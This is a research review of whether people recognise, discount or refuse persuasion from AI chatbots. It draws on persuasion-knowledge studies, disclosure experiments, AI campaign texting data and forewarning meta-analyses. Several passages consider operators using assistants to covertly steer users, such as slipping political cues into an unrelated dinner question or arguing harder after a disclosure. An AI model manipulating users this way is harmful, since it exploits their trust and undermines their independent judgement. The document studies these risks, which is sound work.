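Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, applied this idea to flattery in shops. A salesperson's motive for complimenting a customer is obvious before a purchase and less obvious after it. Some participants took the role of the customer, who is busy with the conversation, and others took the role of an onlooker with attention to spare. When the motive was obvious, both groups considered it in judging the salesperson. When it was less obvious, the customers were less likely than the onlookers to suspect a motive and rated the salesperson as more sincere.

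According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, even busy customers became more suspicious when they had been reminded of persuasion motives beforehand, in a context unrelated to the sale. Reminders of tactics in general did not have this effect. Telling chatbot users who pays for the chatbot and what those funders want might therefore make them more suspicious than warning them about "manipulative techniques" would.

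A chatbot user is more like the customer than the onlooker because she has to read, think about the issue and write replies, although she can pause more easily than a customer in a shop. A researcher or regulator who reads the transcript afterwards is an onlooker. If the persuasion seems blatant to them, that is only weak evidence that the user noticed it. The AI's motive is also less obvious than a salesperson's if people tend to believe that an AI has no intent to persuade them, as Lu, Tormala and Duhachek found.

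People can also be too suspicious. In *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, Main found that customers flattered before a purchase allowed accurately for ulterior motives, while those flattered afterwards reacted more negatively than the situation warranted. Florida State University (2007) describes related research that included 102 people buying sunglasses at a kiosk. This does not contradict Campbell and Kirmani, because a compliment after the sale may arouse less suspicion than one before it and still arouse more than it deserves.

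*Lay Theories of Manipulation* (Khon, Johnson and Hang, 2020) reports five studies in which people with a strong motivation to make sense of their surroundings detected persuasion where it existed, but also where it didn't. So if the public becomes warier of AI, people might refuse honest help more often, as well as manipulation.

### How much persuasion knowledge reduces persuasion

*Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis by Martin Eisend and Farid Tarrahi, combines the results of many studies. Most results showed that persuasion knowledge made people cope more actively and judge marketers' actions less favourably, but the findings varied considerably. *Cruise Through When People Suspect Selling* (2022), from the retail blog Rimtailing, reports that the analysis covered 171 data sets and summarises the effect as halving advertising's power to persuade.

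Halving the persuasive effect would be a large reduction, but it would leave people far from immune. There is no strong reason to expect the same figure for chatbots, because they can answer a person's objections and advertisements can't.

The conditions that changed the size of the effect are more suggestive. Rimtailing reports that persuasion knowledge had a larger negative effect when a pitch seemed personalised, when the product was unfamiliar, and when people had to use the product before they could judge it. The effect was also larger in the United States than in the other countries studied, and larger among adults than among children and teenagers. Its effect on sales weakened when shoppers were highly involved in the decision.

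The result on personalisation suggests that visibly tailoring a message to its target is risky. The result on involvement suggests that conversations carry less risk, because people who spend ten minutes arguing about an issue are usually quite involved in it. Both results come from comparing studies that differ in many other ways, so they are better treated as hypotheses about chatbots than as predictions.

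Persuasion knowledge can even help a persuader. *Beyond Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2017) reports four studies in which thinking about persuasion tactics made people find a message *more* credible when the persuader used a tactic that people regard as trustworthy. For instance, a shopper may recognise that a long guarantee is a sales tactic, but also realise that it would be expensive for the company if the product were poor, and rationally conclude that it is evidence of quality. A chatbot that links every claim to a source users can check might benefit in the same way.

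In *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, Isaac and Calder (2025) see the field as strong at demonstrating effects but still needing to build theory. Without more theory, it is hard to predict which of these effects a new kind of persuader will produce.

### People who knew and were still moved

In flattery studies described by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010), participants read a department store's leaflet that praised their fashion sense. The store's motive was obvious, and people who could take as long as they liked to answer discounted the praise. Those who had five seconds per question rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably. This favourable first reaction seemed to persist alongside the considered one and to have more influence later, including after a three-day delay. An answer given in five seconds is a debatable measure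 of an unconscious attitude, but the result is a reason not to rely on what people say straight after a conversation, because they may sincerely report that they saw through the flattery and still be influenced by it.

People can also trust a persuader more when they agree with him, even if they know his motive. PsyPost's *Persuasive messages with ulterior motives are more effective* describes a study in which Brazilians read an economist's praise for the new president's economic policy. Some learned that he was hoping for a government job, but they still trusted him more if they already shared his opinion. In a second study, a role-play about buying laptops, participants were more likely to suspect a salesperson who said nothing negative. A persuader can therefore lower suspicion by conceding a few drawbacks, which is easy for a chatbot to do.

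*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment on disclosed conflicts of interest. Students estimated the value of jars of coins, which they saw briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accuracy. Advisers examined the jars more closely and suggested a value. Some advisers earned more if the student's estimate was accurate, while others earned more if it was high. The researchers disclosed this conflict of interest to some of the students whose advisers had one.

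| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average estimate by students | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $16.50 | $14.20 | $2.30 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.20 | $16.80 | $3.40 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.20 | $18.10 | $6.10 |

Students who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $2.70 more. But the advisers also knew about the disclosure, and raised their suggestions by $4.00. The students' estimates therefore ended up $1.30 higher than they would have been without the disclosure. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated to offset the scepticism they expected, and that they felt freer to exaggerate once the students had been warned.

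An ideal listener would have anticipated this and subtracted more. The experiment also shows why a test that holds the message fixed can overstate how much awareness protects people. A chatbot has no conscience for disclosure to ease, but an operator who knows that users will see a disclosure can instruct it to argue more forcefully.

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers again found that disclosure backfired when recipients did not discount the advice enough. Showing recipients biased and unbiased advice side by side helped. Sunita Sah's 2019 work qualified the finding about advisers. Where professional norms clearly put the client first, disclosure reminded advisers of those norms and made their advice less biased.

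*The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), reports another way that disclosure can backfire. Participants chose between two lotteries, and an adviser who stood to gain from the worse one recommended it. When the adviser disclosed this interest, participants trusted the recommendation less but felt more pressure to follow it. Refusing would have implied that they thought the adviser was corrupt, or that they were unwilling to help the adviser now that they knew about the interest. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else, when participants could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later.

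This mechanism probably applies less to chatbots, because few people worry much about insulting software, and users can close the window and decide alone. It still shows that distrust and compliance can rise together, so a survey that measures only trust can't establish that people resisted.

Disclosure outside the laboratory has sometimes done very little. In a field experiment that Susannah Rose, Sah and colleagues reported in 2021, a medical centre wrote to patients before their appointments about their doctors' payments from industry. Patients who received the information knew more about the payments, but trusted their doctors no less and were no more likely to miss or cancel visits. They may have had good reason to keep their appointments, since a doctor with a conflict of interest is usually still better than no doctor.

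Some influences work without making a claim that the listener could doubt. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein, Cindy Bryce, David Hagmann and Sachin Rajpal asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which treatments someone would want if they were too ill to say. The form came with one option already selected, either to prolong life or to favour comfort. The researchers told some people about this default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them choose again. The default still influenced their decisions in both cases.

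Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found something similar in 2018 with real money. A default raised contributions to reducing carbon emissions, and telling people about its likely influence, its purpose or both did not significantly change its effect. These results show that influence doesn't always have to be hidden to work. They are weaker evidence about persuasive conversation, because a default can work by saving people effort or by settling a question on which they have no firm view. Learning that someone else chose the default gives them no new reason to prefer the alternative, but learning that someone chose an argument to persuade them gives them a reason to doubt it.

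### Measuring recognition

An assessor first has to decide what people are supposed to recognise. Someone may notice that a chatbot has a goal without knowing which goal, or know the goal without noticing a particular tactic. If a chatbot openly argues for a policy, nearly everyone will recognise its goal, so a high score for recognising the goal doesn't show whether they noticed its false claims.

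Asking people "Was the chatbot trying to persuade you?" may lead those who had not wondered about this to look back over the conversation and find signs of persuasion. It can also change their opinion on the issue, so it is safer to record their final opinion first, then ask an open question such as "What was going through your mind?", and only then ask about persuasion. Raters who don't know which chatbot each participant used can count unprompted mentions of the chatbot's motives in the open answers. This count misses people who noticed something but didn't write it down, so the open and direct questions give rough lower and upper figures for how many people noticed. To measure how the direct question affects final ratings, the assessor can randomly assign half the participants to answer it before giving their rating and half after.

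The wording of prompts matters as well. Many experiments prompt persuasion knowledge by reminding people only of the bad motives behind marketing. *Priming Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2020) compared such prompts with ones that mentioned both good and bad motives, and found in three experiments with more than 2,500 participants that the two kinds could affect scepticism differently. Part of the scepticism that researchers attribute to persuasion knowledge may therefore come from being told that marketers have bad motives.

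A study also needs to ask people who talked to a neutral chatbot whether it was trying to persuade them. Otherwise, people can seem much better at noticing persuasion than they are. Suppose 70 percent of those who talked to a persuasive chatbot say it was trying to persuade them, but so do 50 percent of those who talked to a neutral one. If half of all conversations are with a persuasive chatbot, a person who suspects persuasion is right only 70 times out of 120, or 58 percent of the time.

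Asking people how well they spot persuasion is a poor substitute for testing whether they do. On a widely used scale from 2001, consumers report whether they agree with statements such as "I can see through sales gimmicks used to get consumers to buy". The scale measures how confident people are in their ability, which may have little to do with how often they notice a chatbot's tactics.

Even with a good measure of recognition, researchers who only record recognition and resistance can't show that recognition caused the resistance. Imagine 100 sceptical people who will each move 4 points and 100 trusting people who will each move 12, whether or not they notice the persuasion. If 80 of the sceptical people and 20 of the trusting people notice, those who noticed will move 5.6 points on average and those who didn't will move 10.4, even though noticing had no effect. Resistance can also cause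 recognition, as when an unconvincing argument makes the listener suspect the speaker's motives.

Assigning people at random to see a disclosure solves only part of the problem. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 57 data sets from 61 papers and found that disclosures made people more likely to recognise and resist advertising, and lowered their opinion of the brand and its credibility. It also modelled disclosure as working through recognition. But the studies randomised only who saw a disclosure, not who then recognised the advertising, so the link between recognition and people's responses could still reflect differences between people.

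An assessor can estimate how much noticing persuasion reduces its effect. Suppose a disclosure raises the share of people who recognise the persuasion from 30 to 50 percent and reduces the average effect by 1 point. If the disclosure works only through recognition, the extra 20 percent who noticed account for the whole reduction, so noticing reduced persuasion by 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 points for each of them. That is a strong assumption, because a disclosure can also irritate people or make them doubt a speaker whose purpose they had already recognised. Either reaction would reduce persuasion without increasing recognition, so the 5-point estimate would be too high.

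## Measuring whether people refuse the conversation

People who notice that an AI is trying to persuade them can still choose to talk to it. Most persuasion experiments can't show how often people refuse, because those who would never talk to a chatbot don't sign up. Simon (2026) points out in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that the best evidence that AI persuades comes from researchers who pay people to talk to a chatbot.

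*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) builds on an older distinction in political science between two steps of persuasion. Voters have to *receive* a message before they can *accept* it. Nearly all research on AI persuasion measures acceptance.

In their own data, the first step seems to depend heavily on how researchers recruit people. They ran two experiments on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Only 0.8 to 2.9 percent of the participants assigned to talk to a chatbot failed to give a final answer, compared with at most 0.5 percent of those who watched a video. But when Chen and colleagues used social media adverts to offer people $1 for talking to a similar chatbot, the user typed nothing in 59 percent of the conversations. Both groups were offered money, but Prolific's users had already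 signed up to take part in studies.

A study that uses real phone calls can still miss refusals if people have already agreed to take the calls. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes a study in which an AI phoned about 4,300 Americans and argued with them about government spending for two or three minutes. The participants knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, so anyone who disliked the idea could have stayed out of the study.

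Four measures come closer to capturing refusal:

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness | Whether people say they would take part | Saying yes costs nothing, and people may mispredict what they would do |
| Reply or take-up rate | Whether people respond to an invitation | Many who stay silent never saw the invitation or don't care about the topic |
| Time before leaving | How soon people end a conversation | It leaves out everyone who refused to start, and people also leave when they have what they came for |
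| Later avoidance | Whether people block or ignore the persuader afterwards | Surveys usually record only an intention, and the first message may already have worked |

### What people say they would do

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, measured how willing people said they were to talk with a campaign, using 1,800 participants in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Participants first named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned versions, which described either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot and said the campaign wanted either to inform people or to persuade them. About 450 people in each country read each version.

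Participants then answered questions on 7-point scales. The table shows how many points each feature added or subtracted on average, with "ns" marking differences that were not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Persuading rather than informing, US | Persuading rather than informing, UK | AI rather than human, US | AI rather than human, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 (ns) | −0.23 | +0.02 (ns) | −0.03 (ns) |
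| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Perceived positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |

People clearly disliked both persuasion and AI, but this barely affected their stated willingness to take part. Persuasive intent lowered willingness by about a tenth of a standard deviation. AI made no detectable difference, and the confidence intervals rule out an average drop of more than about 0.2 points in either country.

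The self-defeat argument is about an AI that people know is trying to persuade them, so the most relevant comparison is between the two AI versions. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had predicted that persuasive intent would put people off more when it came from an AI, but their estimates went in the opposite direction. Persuasive intent lowered willingness by about 0.4 points in the UK and 0.3 in the US when the campaigner was human, but by less than 0.1 in both countries when it was an AI. This contrast was statistically significant only in the UK.

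Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that willingness was already so low that it had little room to fall. It averaged 3.58 in the US and 3.80 in the UK, on a scale with a minimum of 1 and a midpoint of 4. Their explanation is plausible, since few people look forward to discussing an issue they care deeply about with someone who disagrees, but those averages did leave some room for a drop.

The results on future avoidance give the argument more support. People may agree to one conversation and then avoid the next, and a campaign that counts only participants would miss that refusal. But respondents were stating their intentions about an imagined encounter, and the study did not measure whether anyone acted on them.

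In the US, each additional point of perceived risk from AI, on a 7-point scale, was associated with a further 0.15-point drop in willingness to talk to the AI compared with the human. This pattern did not appear in the UK. People who see AI as risky differ from others in many ways, so the US result doesn't prove that publicity about AI's dangers would make the public refuse. In the UK, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the AI, so a chatbot might reach some of those who turn human campaigners away.

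The descriptions also never said that the chatbot was unusually persuasive. They tested how people respond to an AI and to a persuasive purpose, but the argument depends on how people respond to the AI's reputation for persuasion. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that the chatbot has beaten professional debaters at changing minds.

### What people do when an AI contacts them

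Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections tried AI on a large scale. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that work from campaign-approved material, can hold thousands of text conversations a day, and sometimes try to change voters' minds. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites CBS News as reporting that 1.7 percent of the voters one campaign targeted replied. Of those who replied, 10 to 20 percent kept talking for an hour or more, or about two or three of every 1,000 people targeted.

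A vendor quoted in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) puts the reply rate at 5 to 10 percent and says 10 to 20 percent of those who reply exchange ten or more texts, though vendors have an interest in high numbers. NPR also reports that a person usually writes the first text and the AI joins in only after the voter replies. In those cases, someone who ignores the text hasn't refused to talk to an AI, because she may not have known one was involved.

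Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election, two organisations that supported the liberal candidate texted voters and disclosed that the sender was "a virtual assistant". According to Wisconsin Public Radio, the text went to more than 1.1 million voters, and over 10,000 responded, or roughly 0.9 percent. The gap between 0.9 and 1.7 percent may not be due to the disclosure, because the two campaigns also had different voters, candidates and wording. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* quotes a vendor who says that some people reply more readily when they know they are texting an AI, though this is an anecdote from someone selling the product.

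Evidence from phone calls is thinner. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported on "Ashley", an AI that identified itself as one while making thousands of calls for Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic candidate for Congress. The campaign's spokesperson called the response mixed, according to iNFOnews. Some people had thorough conversations, while many gave one-word answers, as they might to a bank's automated phone line. A campaign that counted every answered call as a conversation would miss these partial refusals.

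A survey with no persuasive purpose provides a rough baseline for hang-ups. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), an AI interviewer tried to reach 104 adults. Seventy picked up, 29 of them (about 41 percent) hung up during the introduction, and 30 finished the survey. If 41 percent of the people who answered a persuasive AI's calls also hung up during the introduction, that would not be evidence that they were refusing to be persuaded.

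The most widely repeated figure is that only 73 of about 8,000 people agreed to discuss politics with an AI. It comes from Chen and colleagues, who ran two advertising campaigns on Meta's platforms in early 2025. The first invited people to talk to a chatbot without payment, and the second offered a $1 gift card.

| Stage | Unpaid | $1 offered |
|---|---|---|
| Reached by the advert | 14,523 | 8,253 |
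| Responded to it | 650 clicked | 248 took the survey |
| Wrote to the chatbot at least once | 55 (0.4%) | 102 (1.2%) |
| Wrote at least twice | – | 73 (0.9%) |

The other 8,180 people should not be counted as refusing, because most of them just did not respond to an advert, as is usual with adverts. The 248 who took the survey are more informative. Of these, 146 saw the chatbot's opening line, which typically named the issue and asked for their opinion, and left without replying, before the chatbot had made an argument.

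Although 168 people gave an email address to claim the $1 gift card, only 102 wrote anything to the chatbot, so at least 66 asked for the money without starting a conversation. They seem more likely to have been trying to get the dollar quickly than guarding themselves against a dangerous persuader.

### Separating refusal from lack of interest

A low reply rate supports the self-defeat argument only if a human would have got more replies. Campaigns & Elections reports that political texts have become so common that many overwhelmed and annoyed voters ignore them, regardless of who writes them. Even when people read the texts, they may achieve little. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* reports that their effect on turnout is small.

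The human half of Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Average willingness to talk to a human campaigner was also below the midpoint in three of the four groups that read about one. The exception was the British group that read about a human who only wanted to inform them. This suggests that most people who ignore an AI's text are ignoring campaign contact in general, but that is a guess about behaviour based on what people said they would do.

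A campaign could settle the matter by sending three versions of a text to random groups from the same list of voters. One version would come from a volunteer, the second from an AI, and the third from an AI that the text describes as more persuasive than professional campaigners. Suppose the reply rates were 1.7, 1.6 and 1.4 percent:

- 98.3 percent of people would have ignored the volunteer as well, so their silence has nothing to do with AI.
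- The fact that the sender was an AI would have put off another 0.1 percent.
- Its reputation would have put off another 0.2 percent.

The reputation would have reduced replies to the AI by an eighth, from 1.6 to 1.4 percent of the people contacted. The self-defeat argument predicts such a drop, but it would mean only two fewer replies for every 1,000 people. The campaign would need about 58,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Most laboratories could not recruit that many, but an organisation that texts a million voters easily could.

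### What low take-up does to influence

A low reply rate, whatever its cause, greatly reduces a persuader's average effect. Suppose a conversation moves people by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale, a little less than the 13.9 points Hackenburg and colleagues measured. If 1.7 percent of the people contacted have the conversation and the rest don't change, the average change over everyone contacted is 0.017 × 12.6 ≈ 0.2 points.

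This estimate may still be too high, because some people who reply will stop before the AI can persuade them. If only 15 percent of those who reply talk for long enough to be moved, the average falls to about 0.03 points. The people who reply may also be unusual. If most of them already support the candidate, the AI can persuade few of them.

But the average doesn't measure how well the people who reply can resist persuasion. If a campaign texts a million voters, 1.7 percent is 17,000 people, and in the first calculation each of them moves by the full 12.6 points.

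Chen and colleagues calculate the cost of gaining one supporter by dividing the cost of getting one person to receive a message by the message's effect on support. If each conversation costs $3.68 and the effect is 5 percentage points, it takes 20 conversations, or about $74, to gain one additional supporter.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
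|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid advert | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Campaign video before a YouTube clip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives almost the same range, $48 to $75, for the version of the paper in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. So the chatbot looks cheaper than the video even after counting everyone who ignored the adverts.

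That ranking depends on uncertain assumptions, however. In the experiments, the video and the chatbot worked about equally well. Chen and colleagues then asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would survive in a real campaign, where people don't have to pay attention. The median answer was 14 percent, but the researchers used the lowest, 1 percent, and assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. With the median answer, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since the people they recruited on Prolific engaged with it more than those who came through the adverts.

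They also estimate that a take-up rate of 0.9 percent could win a campaign many votes. If the campaign could show the $1 advert to 130 million American adults with the same success, it would get about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube advertising would bring in an estimated 21,000 votes, although this again uses the lowest figure for the video. They still consider ordinary advertising easier to scale, and they warn that their adverts may have done unusually well because a university ran them. But far fewer than 57,000 votes can decide a close election, and a persuader with enough money could cover the extra expense of low take-up.

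### Attention as the bottleneck

Simon and Tadepalli both argue that the main obstacle to AI persuasion is attention. Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the easy part. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli argues that experiments put AI in "easy mode". Unlike the people a canvasser meets on the doorstep, participants volunteer for long conversations full of information, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI as a source by default.

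Tadepalli adds evidence from outside the laboratory. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of this, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. He argues that Republicans should have beaten their polls if the adverts had changed many minds late in the campaign. He also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads.

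Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, similarly concludes that current systems are more persuasive than professionals in the laboratory but probably not in the world. Linch also warns that it is surprisingly hard to know how persuasive AI is today.

Tadepalli's polling evidence is weak. Polls are wrong for many reasons, and an effect of a few tenths of a point would be too small to detect within a four-point error. AI-generated adverts are also a poor test of conversation, which most of the impressive experiments studied. His evidence on reply rates is more relevant, and it is consistent with what Chen and colleagues found with their adverts.

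If limited attention is the main reason people don't engage, though, the self-defeat argument predicts the right outcome but gives the wrong reason for it. People would be ignoring persuasive AI because they are busy and politics bores them, whether or not they had heard that it was powerful. Wariness should grow as a system's reputation spreads, but inattention need not, and a reputation as the world's most persuasive machine might even make people curious enough to try it. Inattention also protects people only when the AI has to start the conversation.

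### Assistants that people already use

An AI assistant doesn't have to get anyone's attention, because its users come to it, sometimes with political questions. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports a Democratic-aligned firm's estimate that chatbots receive 650,000 political questions a week.

The assistant could also bring up politics itself. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the persuasion psychologist Jacob Teeny imagines someone asking a chatbot about dinner and being told that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. People can delete a campaign's text without reading it, but to avoid this message they would have to refuse a conversation they started for another reason.

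Refusing an assistant altogether also means losing its benefits. Suppose an assistant saves a user $100 worth of time each month, but in any month when its operator uses it to steer her, she loses $400 through a bad decision. She should keep it unless she thinks this happens in more than a quarter of months. A rational user can therefore suspect that her assistant sometimes persuades her and still keep using it.

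Trust makes refusal even less likely. A user quickly finds out whether her assistant's recipes work and its spreadsheets add up. After a few hundred good answers, she may reasonably rely on it for such things. She may then, less reasonably, trust it on questions where she can't check the answers and the operator has something to gain. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and grow attached to them, although their own experiments tested only single conversations.

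Users have options between obeying an assistant and abandoning it. They can use it for work but refuse to discuss politics with it, or also ask a competitor's model important questions. But they have to recognise which questions are important, and they would probably not be suspicious of a remark about dinner.

Access to people also doesn't guarantee influence over them. Politics rarely comes up in ordinary chatbot use, and *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, found little change in participants' views. The case for trusted assistants is strongest as a reply to the claim that people will refuse to engage, and it gives much weaker support to the claim that the assistant will change their minds.

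An operator could measure this kind of refusal directly. It could tell a random group of users that their assistant has instructions to promote a particular view, tell another group about some unrelated change to the service, and compare how many in each group stop using the assistant over the following months. It should also count how many keep using the assistant but stop asking it about that subject, since that may be the easiest way for a sensible person to refuse.

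## Testing what a warning does before a persuasive message

People can keep listening to a persuader but give the arguments less weight. Since the early 1960s, psychologists have tested whether a *forewarning* helps people do this. A forewarning tells people in advance that a message is coming, what it will argue, or that the speaker wants to persuade them. Because the experiments measured how much people changed their opinions, they are evidence about whether people discount a message, not whether they refuse to hear it.

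*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined this research in two meta-analyses, one of people's opinions between the warning and the message and one of their opinions after the message. All the messages in the main analyses came from human persuaders, argued against what participants already believed, and followed the warning within 15 minutes.

### Two kinds of warning

Suppose the chair of a town budget meeting announces, "The next speaker will argue that we should close the library." This is a warning of topic and position. If she instead says, "The next speaker is going to try to change your minds," that is a warning of persuasive intent.

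A warning that states a message's topic and position gives people something to argue against. A resident who uses the library can spend the next few minutes thinking of other things to cut and remembering how busy the library is on Saturdays. Psychologists call thinking of objections *counterarguing*. If warnings work this way, they should work better when people care about the topic and have time to think, and they should fail when people are distracted.

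People who are warned only that a message is meant to persuade them don't know its topic, so they can't prepare objections. The warning might instead motivate them to resist. According to reactance theory, people who feel that a message threatens their freedom to hold an opinion will reject it to restore that freedom, whatever its content. Or the warning might put people on guard, so that they look for flaws as they listen. It could then work without a delay between the warning and the message, but it would still depend on people being willing and able to think about what they hear.

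### The founding experiments

In *The Effectiveness of Unanticipated Persuasive Communications*, Allyn and Festinger (1961) had high school students listen to a speaker who favoured a tough policy towards young drivers. They told one group the speaker's view beforehand and asked the other group to judge the speaker's personality. The warned students changed their opinions less, especially those who said the issue mattered to them.

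The unwarned students had a different task as well as no warning. They were judging the speaker's personality, which may have distracted them from problems with the speech, so distraction could explain part of the difference between the groups. Students also decided for themselves whether the issue mattered, and those who cared about it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo addressed the second problem in 1979. They told college students about a proposed university policy that would take effect either soon enough to affect them or years later, when it wouldn't. The warning mentioned persuasive intent and came immediately before the message. It greatly reduced persuasion when the policy was imminent but had little effect when the policy was years away. The students had no time to prepare, so if counterarguing explains the result, they must have done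 it while they listened. Reactance could also explain it, since people may resist threats to their freedom more strongly on matters that affect them.

In 1965, Jonathan Freedman and David Sears examined the delay between a warning and a persuasive message, using high school students and a message in favour of limits on teenage driving. Some students heard the message straight after the warning. Others first filled in a short questionnaire and waited several minutes.

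In two experiments from 1977, Petty and Cacioppo examined more directly what people think between a warning and the message. They warned participants about a message and asked them to write down their thoughts before hearing it. People warned about an issue that affected them wrote thoughts that opposed the coming message and supported their own view. The writing task may have prompted objections that people would not have thought of otherwise, so the results reflect the warning and the writing task combined.

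The table gives Wood and Quinn's estimates in standard deviations. A negative number means warned people ended up further from the speaker's position than the comparison group did.

| Experiment | Warned people | Comparison group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allyn and Festinger, all students | 41 | 46 who heard the speech unwarned | −0.51 |
| – issue mattered to them | 16 | 16 | −0.90 |
| – issue mattered less | 25 | 30 | −0.23 |
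| Petty and Cacioppo 1979, all students | 57 | 59 who received the message unwarned | −0.50 |
| – policy imminent | 20 | 21 | −1.32 |
| – policy years away | 37 | 38 | −0.17 |
| Freedman and Sears, no delay | 121 | 121 who heard no warning or message | +0.16 |
| Freedman and Sears, delay | 171 | 171 who heard no warning or message | +0.09 |
| Petty and Cacioppo 1977, first experiment | 80 | 40 who heard no warning or message | −0.74 |
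| Petty and Cacioppo 1977, second experiment | 30 | 15 who heard no warning or message | −0.75 |

In the top half of the table, −0.50 means that the warning made the message less persuasive. But in the 1977 experiments, the comparison group had heard nothing, so −0.74 means that people ended up further from the speaker's position than if nobody had tried to persuade them. The two results from Freedman and Sears are close together, and neither is reliably different from zero, so by themselves they provide little evidence about timing.

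### How much persuasion a warning prevents

William Benoit published the first meta-analysis of forewarning in 1998. Across 12 studies, warned people were less persuaded than unwarned people, with an average correlation of 0.18, equivalent to about 0.37 standard deviations. Wood and Quinn expanded Benoit's set of studies and found almost the same average across 17 comparisons, 0.38 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.48). The warned group was less persuaded in 14 of the 17. Because the two analyses share studies, their similar averages are weaker confirmation than two independent results would be.

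The two kinds of warning worked about equally well. The average reduction was 0.45 when the warning mentioned only persuasive intent (five studies), 0.42 when it gave only the topic and position (seven studies), and 0.39 when it included both (three studies). If reactance were the main cause, warnings of intent should have worked better. However, these comparisons are between different experiments, and few of the researchers measured whether participants felt their freedom was threatened.

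Warned people discounted the message but still moved toward the speaker's position. In seven comparisons, people who heard both a warning and a message ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to that position than people who heard neither. A 1986 experiment by the Japanese researcher Hiromi Fukada compared warned participants both with people who heard the message unwarned and with people who heard neither. Warned participants finished 0.54 standard deviations below the first group and 0.85 above the second. The message therefore moved unwarned people by roughly 1.4 standard deviations, and the warning removed about two-fifths of that effect.

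The average also combines very different effects on people who had a stake in the issue and people who didn't. In six experiments that compared the two groups, warnings reduced persuasion by 0.92 for people with a stake and by 0.01 for those without.

Two 1992 experiments by Chen, Reardon and colleagues account for some of this contrast. The experiments had only 10 or 20 people in each group and found reductions of 2.31 and 2.70 on involving topics. A reduction of 2.70 would mean that the typical warned person was less persuaded than over 99 percent of unwarned people, which is hard to believe. Without these two experiments, the average reduction falls to about 0.6 for involving topics and stays close to zero for the others. One of the four remaining experiments, which used an election and annual X-rays for tuberculosis as its topics, found the opposite pattern. So involvement probably matters,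 but less than the published average suggests.

The best evidence that warnings work by prompting people to think comes from three experiments in which researchers gave some participants an unrelated task between the warning and the message. Without the task, the warnings reduced persuasion by 1.50, 1.57 and 0.69. With it, warned people were at least as persuaded as unwarned people in all three experiments. It isn't obvious why a few minutes on an unrelated task would remove a purely emotional urge to resist.

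Jacks and Devine later tested the counterarguing explanation more closely. They varied whether people were warned of the message's topic and position, and whether the message followed immediately or after two minutes. People who considered the issue important resisted strongly in every condition, so the warning made no difference. People who considered it less important resisted most when they were warned and had two minutes before the message. Their resistance seemed to come mainly from irritation and less from negative thoughts.

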